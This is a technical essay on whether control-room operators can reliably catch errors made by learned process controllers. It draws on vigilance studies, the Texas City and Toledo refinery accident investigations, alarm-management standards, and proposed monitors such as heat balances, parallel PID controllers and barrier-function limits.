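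Pilots can also be surprised by automation that works as designed. They sometimes misunderstand which mode the autopilot is in and so expect the wrong behaviour from it. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this problem in the 1990s, and such cases are called automation surprises. Immanuel Barshi links them to the difference between being in the loop, where a person controls the machine directly, and being on the loop, where the person supervises and must be ready to step in. He adds that some designs do not make the need to step in obvious. A learned controller may have no modes to confuse, but an operator who cannot predict what the valve should do next will seldom be surprised by what it does.

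The table puts the counts together.

| Study | Who watched | Unannounced failure | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and Kessel | Five flight students | Cursor responds differently | About 31% |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | Six adults | Fuel pump switched off late | 75% |
| Parasuraman and others, in Gawron | Pilots | Engine malfunction that the software missed | Over 40% |
| Vreuls and others, in Gawron | Pilots | Autopilot goes dead | 18% |
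| Vreuls and others, in Gawron | Pilots | Autopilot drifts | 2% |

The drifting autopilot was the only failure that people missed less than 10% of the time. In that case, the aircraft visibly left its path within seconds, and the pilot had little else to watch for.

### Why a long good record lowers detection

In *Ironies of Automation*, which is mainly about process plants, Bainbridge (1983) concludes from vigilance studies that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. In those studies, which date from the 1940s onward, people watched a display for rare signals. Drivers supervising a partly automated car in a simulator also miss more hazards as a 40-minute drive goes on, and they report high workload and stress even though they do little but watch. Plants often ask operators to log readings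 so that they keep looking, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Fatigue is only part of the explanation. Rare failures would lower detection even in an observer who never tired, because a rare cause needs stronger evidence. Suppose the drum's operator checks the trend once an hour and judges one quantity, such as how far the level is from its usual value at this load. In normal operation that quantity varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and a failure shifts it by 2. The rule with the lowest total cost is to act when the observation is more than β times as likely under a failure as under normal operation:

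β = ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the chance that a failure is present at a given look. With a shift of 2, the rule is to act when the quantity exceeds 1 + ln(β)/2. This example assumes that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

| Failure frequency | β | Act above | Failures caught at one look | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 looks (six weeks) | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | About 4 a day |
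| Once in 87,600 looks (ten years) | 88 | 3.2 | 11% | About 5 a year |

The sign is equally clear and the operator equally careful in both rows. The operator in the second row catches far fewer failures because almost every odd-looking trend in ten years has a harmless cause, and stopping the feed for each one would make the plant impossible to run. Real operators don't compute β, but they learn from experience how often an odd trend matters. The table leaves out that a persistent fault gives them more than one chance to notice it.

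Parasuraman and colleagues offer a second mechanism, from the psychologist Ellen Langer. A person who first meets a device in one context forms a fixed attitude to it, and similar encounters reinforce that attitude. Routine, repetition and very high or very low workloads encourage this. That would explain why people stayed alert when the software's reliability kept changing, since its behaviour was never consistent enough for a fixed attitude to form. A learned controller that has run for four years without recognised problems would give its operators that consistency.

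An operator's idea of normal can also change during a failure. Wickens and Kessel assume that people collect evidence of a change over time, which should make detection more likely the longer a failure lasts. But they add that people eventually begin to accept the new behaviour as normal, so the evidence loses its value and detection is best at some intermediate time. The failures they studied lasted seconds. If the same thing happens over days, it applies to the reactor that drifts from 90 to 70 °C, where each twelve-hour shift sees the temperature fall by 2 °C from a starting point that the previous shift had already accepted.

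Bainbridge notes that good automatic controllers, in particular, can "camouflage" a failure. The controller keeps correcting for a growing fault, so the trend stays flat until the fault is too large for it to correct. Operators also cannot check each decision a fast computer makes. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the errors that matter here produce acceptable-looking results.

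### Operators in simulated plants

Simulated process plants bring the task closer to a real console. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control* compared how operators monitored a simulated pasteurisation plant in normal running with how well they handled faults. Operators who handled faults well had checked the whole plant often, while those who handled them badly had checked less often and focused on a few variables. Everyone had the same interface and automation, so the large differences between them came from the operators themselves. This supports selecting and training operators for the job, although it doesn't show that training would turn a poor monitor into a good one.

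Experiencing faults also changes how operators use automatic controllers. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a University of Illinois thesis, reports experiments in which a fault altered operators' trust over several later trials. Trust, operators' confidence in their own control, and individual bias together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used three automatic controllers. On a plant where the controller does not visibly fail and operators seldom take over, they have no reason to trust it less, and their confidence in their own control probably declines from lack of practice.

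Operators can bring an upset under control while understanding it poorly. *Performance Monitoring of Control Room Operators through Eye Gaze Analysis* describes a simulated plant upset in which operators brought 91% of the tasks under control. Eye tracking showed that nearly 12% of the successful operators looked at the screen much as the unsuccessful ones did, paying little attention to the variables that the disturbance directly affected. A drill that scores only the outcome, like the index-card tests at the chemical companies, would pass all of these operators.

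Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested an AI that recommends actions to control room operators. The AI combined a probabilistic model of the process with reinforcement learning. They tested it in a simulator of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air, with 80 alarms, some of them deliberately irrelevant. In the first of three scenarios, the automatic pressure control on a tank stopped working and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, a temperature control failed in the heat recovery section, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague went to repair the fault.

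The AI's advice improved performance and reduced mental workload. It could also reduce situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, as people came to depend on the guidance. Earlier support systems for nuclear operators had also saved time and effort, but Mietkiewicz and colleagues note that the two studies they discuss did not measure situation awareness. Situation awareness is the most important measure for a detection credit, because an operator who has stopped following the process has nothing to compare the advice with.

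The formaldehyde experiment gives no rate at which operators catch bad advice, because the AI did not go wrong in any of the three scenarios. Each began with a fault in the plant, and the AI was there to help. The experiment also differs from the drum's case because an adviser leaves the last action to a person, whereas the ENEOS controller moves the valves itself.

An older experiment with ship's systems, described by Gawron, shows why that difference may matter. Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing disturbances. One required students to enter values from the affected subsystem before it gave an answer, and the other diagnosed the fault on its own. Both gave the same advice, but students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed the aids, students who had used the interactive one solved problems in a more orderly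 way. ENEOS operators had something like the interactive aid during the six months when they entered the controller's recommendations by hand, and something like the automatic one after that.

### How nuclear operators search for trouble

The laboratory participants mostly waited for signals. Skilled operators in real control rooms behave differently, according to a field study by Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns. The researchers observed and interviewed operators during normal running at two Canadian nuclear plants, one with almost entirely hard-wired analogue instruments and one with somewhat more computer displays. In a talk for the Krasnow Institute for Advanced Study, Roth said they set out to examine the assumption that normal operation is placid and that monitoring is then like a vigilance task.

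*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* reports that the difficulty lay in picking out the signs that mattered from a noisy background, not in spotting a faint sign on a quiet panel. Operators had developed their own strategies for this, which were much alike at both plants. *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, a later study by the same group, observed 11 operators for about 88 hours in a plant with more automation and more computer displays. These operators managed their workload to stay within what they could handle. The computer-based control room also required them to know more about the interface.

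The field studies are the best evidence that operators notice unannounced failures. The operators actively looked for trouble, unlike the passive observers in the vigilance studies, and the half-hour limit on attention to a single dull display may not apply to someone who moves between many. But the researchers recorded the operators' strategies and did not insert faults to count how many those strategies caught. Operators also manage their workload by checking some things less often, and a loop that has given no trouble for years is a sensible choice. The Honeywell survey found so many badly performing loops that an operator has plenty that need attention more than a learned controller in automatic.

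### Do selection, training and slow dynamics compensate?

Most experiments used students, but the evidence that professional operators are immune to missing failures is weak. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review also finds that people over-rely on imperfect decision aids despite training and instructions. Students may be better stand-ins for operators in studies of workload. *Novices as models of expert operators* reports experiments for the US nuclear regulator in which students did a simplified version of the operators' task and faced comparable mental demands, which the researchers took as grounds for using students to study workload.

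Some kinds of training seem to help. The students who had controlled the system by hand became better at monitoring it, and the operators who scanned the whole pasteurisation plant coped better with faults. Both results suggest an advantage for plants whose supervisors have recently run the unit themselves. Bainbridge warned that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Experienced operators who only monitor may lose them too.

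Slow dynamics are the strongest part of the reply. Vigilance researchers find that longer signals are easier to detect, as Gawron notes, and a fault that lasts for hours gives an operator many chances. If each look at the drum's trend has a 40% chance of revealing the drift, and the looks are independent, the chance of noticing within five looks is:

1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92

Five looks in the eight hours before the high-level alarm is a modest number, and it would meet the 90% standard even at a poor detection rate of 40% per look. At the 11% rate from the earlier table, meeting the standard would take 20 looks.

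The assumption that the checks are independent is weak. An operator who attributes the rising level to a change in load will probably do the same an hour later. If one operator in five keeps explaining the drift away, overall detection can't exceed 80%, however often operators check. An operator starting a new shift may see the drift afresh, but the outgoing operator may pass on the explanation at handover.

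## What do plant accidents and alarm records show about operators as a safeguard?

In the laboratory experiments, failures lasted seconds or minutes and nobody came to harm. Accident investigations cover operators who had hours to notice a real hazard, and investigators can use control-system records to compare what the console displayed with what was happening in the plant. All the accidents described here happened on plants with conventional controls, so they are evidence about how people respond to a misleading console, but not about how a learned controller goes wrong.

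### Texas City: a falling reading in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured another 180. It happened during the start-up of a 170-foot (52 m) distillation tower that splits raffinate, a petrol ingredient, into light and heavy streams. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the investigation report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs the sequence of events from computer records, interviews and instrument tests.

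The tower's level transmitter covered a span of only 5 feet (1.5 m), within the bottom 9 feet. The tower had two high-level alarms. One took its signal from the transmitter and sounded at 72% of the span. The other had its own switch and should have sounded at about 78%.

The night shift started filling the tower soon after 2 a.m. The transmitter's alarm came on at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the explosion, more than ten hours later. The separate alarm never sounded, and nobody noticed or reported that it had failed. When the operator stopped the feed, the transmitter read 99%, but the liquid had reached about 13 feet (4 m), well above the top of the transmitter's span.

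The day-shift board operator learned little at handover. The logbook recorded only that the night shift had brought some raffinate into the unit, and the transmitter's alarm had already been acknowledged when he arrived. At 9:51 a.m. he resumed the feed at about 20,000 barrels a day. He kept the outlet valve shut because he believed he had been told not to send heavy raffinate to storage. Little or nothing left the tower for the next three hours. The table compares the console readings with the level that the CSB calculated afterwards.

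| Time | Reading on the console | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The reading fell because of the way the transmitter worked. It weighed a metal body hanging in the liquid, which seems lighter as the liquid rises around it. Once the liquid covers the body completely, a further rise makes no difference, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident showed that the flooded transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with a specific gravity of 0.705. If the reading is proportional to density, then:

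flooded reading = specific gravity / 0.705

The raffinate had a specific gravity of about 0.67 when cold, which gives a level reading of 95%. At 300 °F (149 °C), the temperature at the base when the tower overflowed, its specific gravity was about 0.55, which gives the 78% shown on the console, so the operators were in effect reading the liquid's temperature rather than its level.

The falling reading also seemed plausible to the board operator, who expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up and liquid moved into other equipment, as it had in earlier start-ups. He took the silence of the separate alarm as confirmation that the level had come down. A sight glass on the tower could have shown the actual level, but it had been too dirty to read for years.

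Only one pair of readings on the console was clearly inconsistent. When the operator shut the outlet valve shortly before he resumed the feed, the flow reading on that line dropped from 12,000 to 4,300 barrels a day and stayed near that level. A closed valve doesn't pass that much, so either the meter was wrong or the valve was leaking badly. The operator said he knew the valve was shut, but the false flow reading still made the situation look less serious by suggesting that some liquid was leaving.

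### What a mass balance would have revealed

The mass balance used earlier for the drum would have exposed the overfilling even with the faulty flow meter. Taking both flow readings at face value, the tower was gaining:

(20,000 − 4,300) / 24 ≈ 650 barrels an hour

The tower held about 3,700 barrels, so the transmitter's 5-foot span held roughly 110, which the feed delivered in ten minutes. By 12:59 p.m., when liquid began to leave the tower, the calculated gain was about 2,050 barrels, more than half the tower's capacity, but the level reading had fallen. The meter error understated the gain by only about a fifth.

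The operator didn't know that the night shift had already filled the heat exchangers and pipes, so he could reasonably have thought that the first few hundred barrels of feed were going there. It would have been much harder to explain where two thousand barrels had gone.

The console made the comparison difficult because it displayed the feed and product flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. The start-up procedure did not tell the operator to calculate it, and his training did not cover it. He was also running two other units, and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row on five to six hours of sleep a night. The CSB judged that fatigue probably contributed. Under these conditions, he was unlikely to calculate the balance unprompted.

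### A correct action that came too late

By 12:41 p.m., the rising liquid had compressed the gas above it and raised the tower's pressure to 33 psi (228 kPa). The operators noticed the high pressure but attributed it to overheating, which was common in start-ups, so they vented gas and cut the fuel to the furnace that heated the tower.

The board operator also became concerned that no heavy raffinate was flowing out, and opened the outlet valve in steps from 12:42. Flow began at 12:59. Opening the outlet was right in principle, but by then it brought the overflow closer, because the hot liquid leaving the bottom passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The liquid higher in the tower expanded and began to boil, and at about 1:14 it spilled over the top into the vapour line. Its weight opened three relief valves, which sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the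 air. Raffinate shot out of the stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour.

In LOPA terms, the operator acted after the maximum allowable response time had passed. The feed was still running after the relief valves opened, although stopping it was the simple step that a written response to a high-level alarm would have included.

### What the hazard reviews had assumed

In 1993, a HAZOP team listed the tower's level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling. A separate review of the relief system treated overfilling as not credible because the tower had a level transmitter with an alarm. Neither review led the refinery to put the instruments on its list of critical equipment.

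The CSB found no maintenance history for the transmitter in the five years before the accident. Its calibration data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. Operators had reported the separate alarm as faulty several times in two years, and maintenance staff had closed work orders without completing the repair. Technicians began checking the critical alarms the day before the accident but stopped when a supervisor told them there was no time.

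On paper, the separate alarm gave the operator a second source of information, as the independence rules require, but the operators did not know its set point, so they could not tell what its silence meant. A PFD for an operator response therefore assumes that somebody maintains the sensor and tells the operator when it is out of service.

### Milford Haven, Three Mile Island and Buncefield

At Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, operators pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. The outlet valve's indicated position was one misleading reading. According to the CSB, HSE later recommended that control systems give operators an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the mass balance. HSE also recommended an automatic device to prevent overfilling, such as a feed cut-off.

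In 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. A panel light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open, so it went out when the signal stopped, even though the valve was still open. Operators concluded that the valve was shut, and more than two hours passed before anyone blocked the leak. At Buncefield, the misleading indication came from the stuck tank gauge.

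In all four accidents, at least one instrument or indicator was wrong, and comparing it with an independent measurement would have exposed the error. The learned controller's error on the drum causes no such disagreement between measurements. But the Texas City operators were also looking at a plausible trend within the normal range, and they already had an explanation for it.

### Which alarms deserve an operator's attention

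At Texas City, the tower's high-level alarm had been on for hours when the day shift arrived, which was normal during start-ups. Over 19 start-ups in five years, it came on 65 times and was active for more than 50 hours in total. The low-level alarm came on nine times and was active for about five hours. Operators deliberately kept the level high because losing it could damage the furnace. BP had set no safe upper limit for the tower's level, so operators had no stated point at which they had to act.

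Alarm rationalisation is meant to prevent this. A team asks what each alarm warns of, what the operator should do about it, how much time there is, and how bad the outcome would be. The team removes any alarm that calls for no action and gives each of the others a limit and a priority. For the Texas City tower, asking what the operator should do about a high level would have exposed the missing limit.

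Three documents guide alarm management: the British industry guide EEMUA 191, the American standard ISA-18.2 (the CSB used its 2016 edition), and the international standard IEC 62682, which largely follows ISA-18.2 and has been in its second edition since 2022. They treat about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as acceptable over the long run, and about two as the most a person can manage. More than ten in ten minutes is an alarm flood. ISA-18.2 recommends that a console spend less than about 1% of the time in flood, measured over at least 30 days.

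The standards also include ways to stop an alarm from repeating. A deadband keeps an alarm from clearing until the variable has moved back past the limit by a set amount. On the drum, ripples around 3.2 m could set off the high-level alarm dozens of times, but with a deadband of 0.1 m it would not clear until the level fell to 3.1 m. A 30-second delay before the alarm sounds would also filter out the ripples, and would leave the operator 15.5 of the 16 minutes available. Operators can also shelve an alarm, which hides it for a set time.

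### Toledo: 3,712 alarms in twelve hours

The fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, on 20 September 2022 is a well-documented example of what happens when the alarm rate far exceeds these figures. CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024) includes the alarm record of the console involved for the day of the fire and the months before it.

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Ten-minute periods in flood |
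|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| February | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| March | 8.1 | 1.3% |
| July, during start-up | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| August, with a partial shutdown and restart | 15.4 | 3.9% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

These figures are from a single console, so they are weak evidence about the industry as a whole, but they show how quickly a console's alarm rate can change. Its operators had fewer than six alarms an hour in January and February, which meets the guidance, and fewer than ten on the day before the fire.

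On the morning of the fire, the refinery shut down a unit that treats naphtha, a light petroleum liquid, because of a leak, but kept running the crude oil tower upstream. Between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., the console received 3,712 alarms, an average of one every 12 seconds. From 7 a.m. onwards, only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms.

At 5:41 p.m., a vessel on the crude tower was overfilling, and an operator opened a valve that sent naphtha to another tower, which was then handling only vapour. The naphtha overflowed through a bypass line into a drum that normally held fuel gas. The drum's high-level alarm came on at 6:10, but the board operator did not radio the outside operators until 6:17. In those seven minutes, 55 alarms came in.

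The outside operators responded to the high level as they usually did, by draining the drum. Two of them released naphtha to the ground, and the vapour ignited at 6:46, killing both. The valve feeding the overflow stayed open until 7:04.

The operators therefore detected the high level and responded to it, but did not find out where the liquid was coming from, although that information was on the console. The most frequent alarm in the last 75 minutes warned of high flow from the overflowing section to the fuel gas drum, and the CSB found no evidence that anybody in the control room acted on it. One board operator recalled that "almost everything's in manual and alarms are still just pouring in".

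In 2019 a HAZOP team had considered a high level in the drum and judged it "reasonable to expect that the situation will be detected" in time. The team assumed the liquid would be the non-flammable water solution that normally collected there and did not consider naphtha. The refinery also had no written instructions for troubleshooting a high level in the drum, so the operators had to improvise.

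### Would better alarm design have been enough?

The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable, and that the operators could then have stopped the naphtha. Its figures suggest that these tools alone would have left a heavy load. In the last 75 minutes, the console received 765 alarms from 203 different sources, and the six most frequent sources produced 47.2% of them. If the refinery had silenced those six completely:

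765 × (1 − 0.472) / 7.5 ≈ 54 alarms in ten minutes

If each of the 203 sources had sounded only once, there would still have been 27 alarms in ten minutes, nearly three times the flood threshold. EEMUA describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after an upset as hard to cope with, and more than 100 as excessive, with operators very likely to abandon the alarm system. From the start of the night shift, at about 4:50 p.m., until the fire, the console received 24 to 281 alarms in every ten minutes.

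Reducing the load further would have meant suppressing alarms that no longer mattered once equipment had shut down, or putting the crude unit into a safe state earlier. The CSB thought shutting the unit down, or circulating the liquid without processing it, would probably have let the operators cope. It recommended that the refinery's owner clearly authorise staff to stop unsafe work, particularly during alarm floods.

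The CSB also criticised ISA-18.2's recommended monthly target of 1% of time in flood. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so a plant could have a seven-hour flood on one shift every month and still meet the target. On the day of the fire, 99 of the 144 ten-minute periods (68.75%) had floods, which is 2.3% of the periods in a 30-day month. The figure for August was higher than 2.3%, but BP's own scale rated that month as "improving". The CSB asked the standard's publisher to add targets for single floods, including their length and peak rate.

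Load also reduces the time an operator has to respond. At Toledo, seven minutes passed before the radio call. The same delay on the drum would leave nine of the 16 minutes after the alarm, too few for a ten-minute decision.

### A PFD of 0.5 for an unproven alarm system

One proposal is that an alarm in an alarm system of unproven performance should earn a PFD no better than 0.5. For the drum, with a control loop that fails once in ten years, this changes the result to:

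0.1 per year × 0.5 = 0.05 per year

An overflow is then expected once in 20 years instead of once in 100. Analysts who work in whole powers of ten would probably give no credit for a factor of two.

There is a good reason to expect a value well above 0.1, because loop failures and alarm floods tend to happen together. Suppose a console is in flood 1% of the time, and the operator's PFD is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.8 during a flood. These numbers are invented. If failures came at random times, the average PFD would be 0.107, and the floods would hardly matter. But if 30% of the dangerous failures occur during upsets, when the console is in flood:

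PFD = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31

The monthly flood percentage is the same in both cases. A reviewer who uses it to justify a credit relies on the console's average over the month, but the credit depends on conditions in the hour when the alarm is needed.

Under the proposal, it is hard to decide what counts as proof. In January and February 2022, the Toledo console met the usual targets for average alarm rate and time in flood. A reviewer who accepted those two months as proof would have given its alarms a PFD of 0.1, seven months before the fire. Records from start-ups and upsets would be a better test, because the console was in flood 13% of the time during start-up in July.

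When a learned controller's error sets off no alarm, the alarm load matters only indirectly, because operators with fewer alarms to handle have more time to look at trends.

### What accident records leave out

Accident reports leave out the dangerous failures that operators caught in time. If operators caught 95 of every 100, the accident files would contain only the other five, and operators would appear to catch none. The CSB cites two large collections of cases with this limit. Henry Kister, a specialist in distillation, reviewed 900 tower malfunctions and found that half of those that began at the tower's base involved high liquid level. HSE analysed 718 losses of containment and found overflow to be the second most common cause. Neither figure gives the probability that an operator will fail to correct a high level, because nobody counted the high levels that operators did correct.

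Companies can keep poor records even of their failures. The CSB documented eight serious incidents from 1994 to 2004 involving the drum and stack that released the raffinate at Texas City, but site management had investigated only three of them.

The Texas City start-up records come closest to counting successes as well as failures. The liquid level rose beyond the transmitter's range in 15 of the 19 start-ups, and only the last ended in disaster. One failure in 15 is a rate of about 7%, which is consistent with a PFD of 0.1, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence.

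The 14 others are also doubtful successes, because the records don't show that an operator recognised the overfilling and corrected it. Large swings in level were usual in start-ups, and the level may have come back into range as liquid moved through the unit. In two start-ups since the beginning of 2003, the pressure exceeded the set points of the relief valves, which probably released vapour. Engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of these deviations, although the data were on their own computers. The crews probably concluded from the good outcomes that filling a tower beyond its gauge was safe.

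Toledo had a clearer recovery in 2019, when a boiler trip cut off steam across the refinery and naphtha overflowed through the same bypass into the same fuel gas drum. The operators drained the drum to the flare system and the sewer, changed the crude oil feed, and reduced the naphtha flow. No naphtha reached the ground. This is evidence that operators can stop such an overflow, but it is one case, and the published account doesn't give the alarm rate or how long the operators took.

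The refinery investigated the 2019 event but acted only on a plugged section elsewhere in the plant, and it didn't effectively tell its board operators what had happened in the drum. The incident report had recorded a sign that the drum held naphtha. The drum had two level instruments. One used radar to find the liquid's surface, whatever the liquid was. The other measured the pressure of the liquid column and converted it to a level using the density of the usual water solution. In 2019 the radar read 100% while the pressure instrument stayed at about 65%, as it would if the liquid were about 65% as dense as the solution. The two readings disagreed in the same way in 2022. After the fire, the refinery added an alarm that sounds when they differ by more than 10%.

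## What measures can make a learned controller's errors detectable?

A learned controller can drive a process into unsafe conditions while every instrument reads correctly. Comparing two instruments, as the Toledo refinery now does, can't reveal this kind of error, so engineers have to give the operator something else to compare the process with.

An operator's response to such a monitor is credited under the same conditions as a response to any other alarm. Many of the design patterns appear in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged Indian edition of an ISO/IEC technical report. The report favors a system that tolerates a failed AI component over one that relies only on improving the component.

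### Alarms on the harmful quantity

The drum already has an alarm on its level, the quantity that causes harm. When the learned controller drains 3 m³ an hour too little, the high-level alarm sounds after 8 hours, leaving 5 hours 20 minutes to respond. Giving the alarm its own transmitter doesn't help in that case, because the controller's transmitter is correct. It helps when a biased transmitter misleads the controller and would also delay an alarm that used it. False alarms do little harm here, since a level of 3.2 m needs a response whatever caused it.

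The reactor needs a low-temperature alarm with a limit for each grade, because a second thermometer would only confirm that the contents are at 70 °C. For the 90 °C grade, a limit of 85 °C would trigger the alarm after 30 hours of drift. False alarms would occur at grade changes, when the temperature has to pass through the ranges of other grades. A plant that changes grade twice a week would get about 100 a year unless the control system suspends the alarm during each change. If somebody then forgets to restore it, no alarm will sound when the temperature drifts.

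### Balances and calculated hazards

A mass balance detects the drum's error only if a faulty flow meter caused it. False alarms should be rare, because meter errors of 1% add up to at most 0.13 m in the two hours between restarts, which is below the 0.2 m limit.

A heat balance does more for the reactor. The heat that the reaction releases must either warm the incoming feed or leave through the cooling system, so the control system can work out how much feed has reacted and how much remains:

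unreacted feed = 4 − (warming of the feed + cooling) / 55.6

Both terms are in degrees, with the cooling expressed as the temperature drop it would cause in the liquid flowing through. With feed entering at 25 °C, the terms are 65 and 146.3 at 90 °C, which leaves 0.20 kmol/m³ unreacted. At 70 °C they are 45 and 133.4, which leaves 0.79 kmol/m³ unreacted.

If the cooling measurement has a standard error of 2%, the calculated unreacted feed has a standard error of about 0.053 kmol/m³. An alarm set at 0.30 kmol/m³ would sound after 35 hours of drift, and one set at 0.40 would sound after 60 hours. The lower setting gives earlier warning but also more false alarms, which can outweigh that advantage. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and partner agencies in six other countries,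 advises operators of critical infrastructure to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

Suppose the system makes one estimate an hour, 8,760 a year, with independent and normally distributed errors. Suppose also that the controller really drifts once in ten years. An estimate crosses 0.40 by chance, at 3.8 standard errors, about 0.6 times a year:

share of alarms that are real = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6) = 0.14

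| Alarm limit, kmol/m³ | Sounds after | False alarms a year | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 35 hours | About 250 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.40 | 60 hours | About 0.6 | 1 in 7 |

Operators who have stopped the feed for 250 false alarms will stop responding. The later alarm gives the operator 25 fewer hours of warning, but those hours aren't needed, because a cooling failure could heat the contents to 110 °C only after about 106 hours of drift. Real meter errors aren't independent from hour to hour, so a biased coolant meter would more likely produce one long false alarm than many short ones.

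The control system can also calculate the unreacted feed from the temperature and the rate constant, then use it to calculate the peak temperature that would follow a loss of cooling. An alarm on a calculated peak of 104 °C would sound after 75 hours. This estimate is much steadier because a thermometer is usually accurate to a fraction of a degree, but it relies on the rate constant. If a contaminant halved the reaction rate at 90 °C, the calculation would still give a peak of 101 °C when the true peak was 111 °C. The heat balance would put the unreacted feed at about 0.38, close enough to its limit that the heat balance alarm would probably sound within a few hours.

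The operator responds to either alarm by stopping the feed and keeping the cooling on. At 80 °C the unreacted feed then halves in about 9 minutes. The reactor's drift, which previously gave no warning, now triggers an alarm, and the operator has more than a day to carry out a simple response, so that response can be credited as a safeguard. However, somebody must first recognise unreacted feed as a hazard, and a design team that left it out of the controller's reward could easily leave it out of the alarms too.

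### A conventional controller in parallel

Engineers can leave the old PID controller running beside the learned one, so that it receives the measurements and calculates an output that never reaches the valve. An alarm then sounds when the two outputs differ by more than a set amount. On the drum, the learned controller holds the valve 2.5 points too far closed, and the level rises by 0.15 m an hour. With the PID controller's 50 points of valve opening per metre:

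gap after *t* hours = 2.5 + 50 × 0.15 × *t*

The gap reaches 10 points after one hour, seven hours before the high-level alarm. The comparison would also expose a drum that had settled at 3 m, where the high-level alarm never sounds, because the PID controller's output would correspond to a fully open valve. Engineers have to leave the summed-error term out of the comparison, because the PID controller's output never reaches the valve and the term would keep growing.

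An alarm that compares the learned controller's output with a PID controller's will often sound when the learned controller is working well. If the drum takes a surge of 12 m³ an hour once a day and the learned controller correctly absorbs it, the PID output is 15 points higher after half an hour. That causes 365 false alarms a year, against one real error in ten years. Delaying the alarm by three hours would filter out surges that drain away in that time. The alarm would then sound 4 hours into the drift, still 9 hours 20 minutes before overflow, and the operator would respond by switching to the PID controller.

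Comparing the learned controller with a PID controller won't reveal a biased level transmitter, because both use the same wrong reading. For the reactor, the PID controller needs a set point. If the recipe sets it at 90 °C, a gap between the two controllers appears early in the drift. If the plant lets the learned controller choose the temperature, a gap may only mean that it has found a cheaper way to run the reactor.

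There is little field evidence for this measure. The closest example is the six months in which ENEOS operators reviewed the controller's recommendations, acting as the second controller themselves. No one had managed to automate that tower with conventional control, so there was no PID output to compare with. The sites that gain most from a learned controller may often also lack a conventional controller to compare with.

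### Limits on the output and its rate of change

ENEOS also kept its controller within rule-based limits. On the drum, engineers might limit the output to between 30% and 70% and its movement to 5 points a minute. A steady output of 47.5% stays within both limits indefinitely, so they don't reveal the error or give the operator anything to respond to.

Output limits reduce how bad a controller error can get. With a minimum opening of 30%, the valve still passes 36 m³ an hour, so the drum takes 100 minutes to overflow from 2 m instead of 40, and the operator has 40 minutes after the alarm instead of 16. The limits don't help if the valve sticks shut, so the review still needs the shorter times for that cause.

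Tighter limits would catch smaller errors, but the Indian standard's text contains a warning about them. A simple limit can constrain a learned component so much that its behaviour copies the limiter, which removes the reason for having it. The drafters add that limits on the output don't usually suit a process that responds slowly, because the danger lies in the state of the process. They suggest a barrier function, a limit that tightens as the process nears the edge of its safe region. For the drum it might be:

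greatest allowed rise = (3.2 − level) / 2 metres an hour

The limiter allows the level to rise by 0.6 m an hour at 2 m, but by only 0.15 m an hour at 2.9 m. The faulty controller is filling the drum at 0.15 m an hour, so the limiter starts to open the valve further when the level reaches 2.9 m, 6 hours into the drift. The level then rises slowly towards 3.2 m without reaching it. The drum no longer overflows, but the high-level alarm never sounds either, and the controller's error can persist for months.

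An alarm that sounds when the limiter takes over restores the warning. On this drum the limiter would also act during every daily surge, so the alarm would need the same three-hour delay, which does no harm while the limiter holds the level. But the limiter relies on the inflow meter. If the meter reads 3 m³ an hour low, the level rises past the high-level alarm and settles at 3.5 m.

### Inputs unlike the training data

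A monitor can also check whether the plant is still within the conditions covered in the controller's training. If engineers trained the drum's controller on inflows from 40 to 70 m³ an hour and a new line raises the inflow to 85, a simple range check triggers an alarm before the level has moved.

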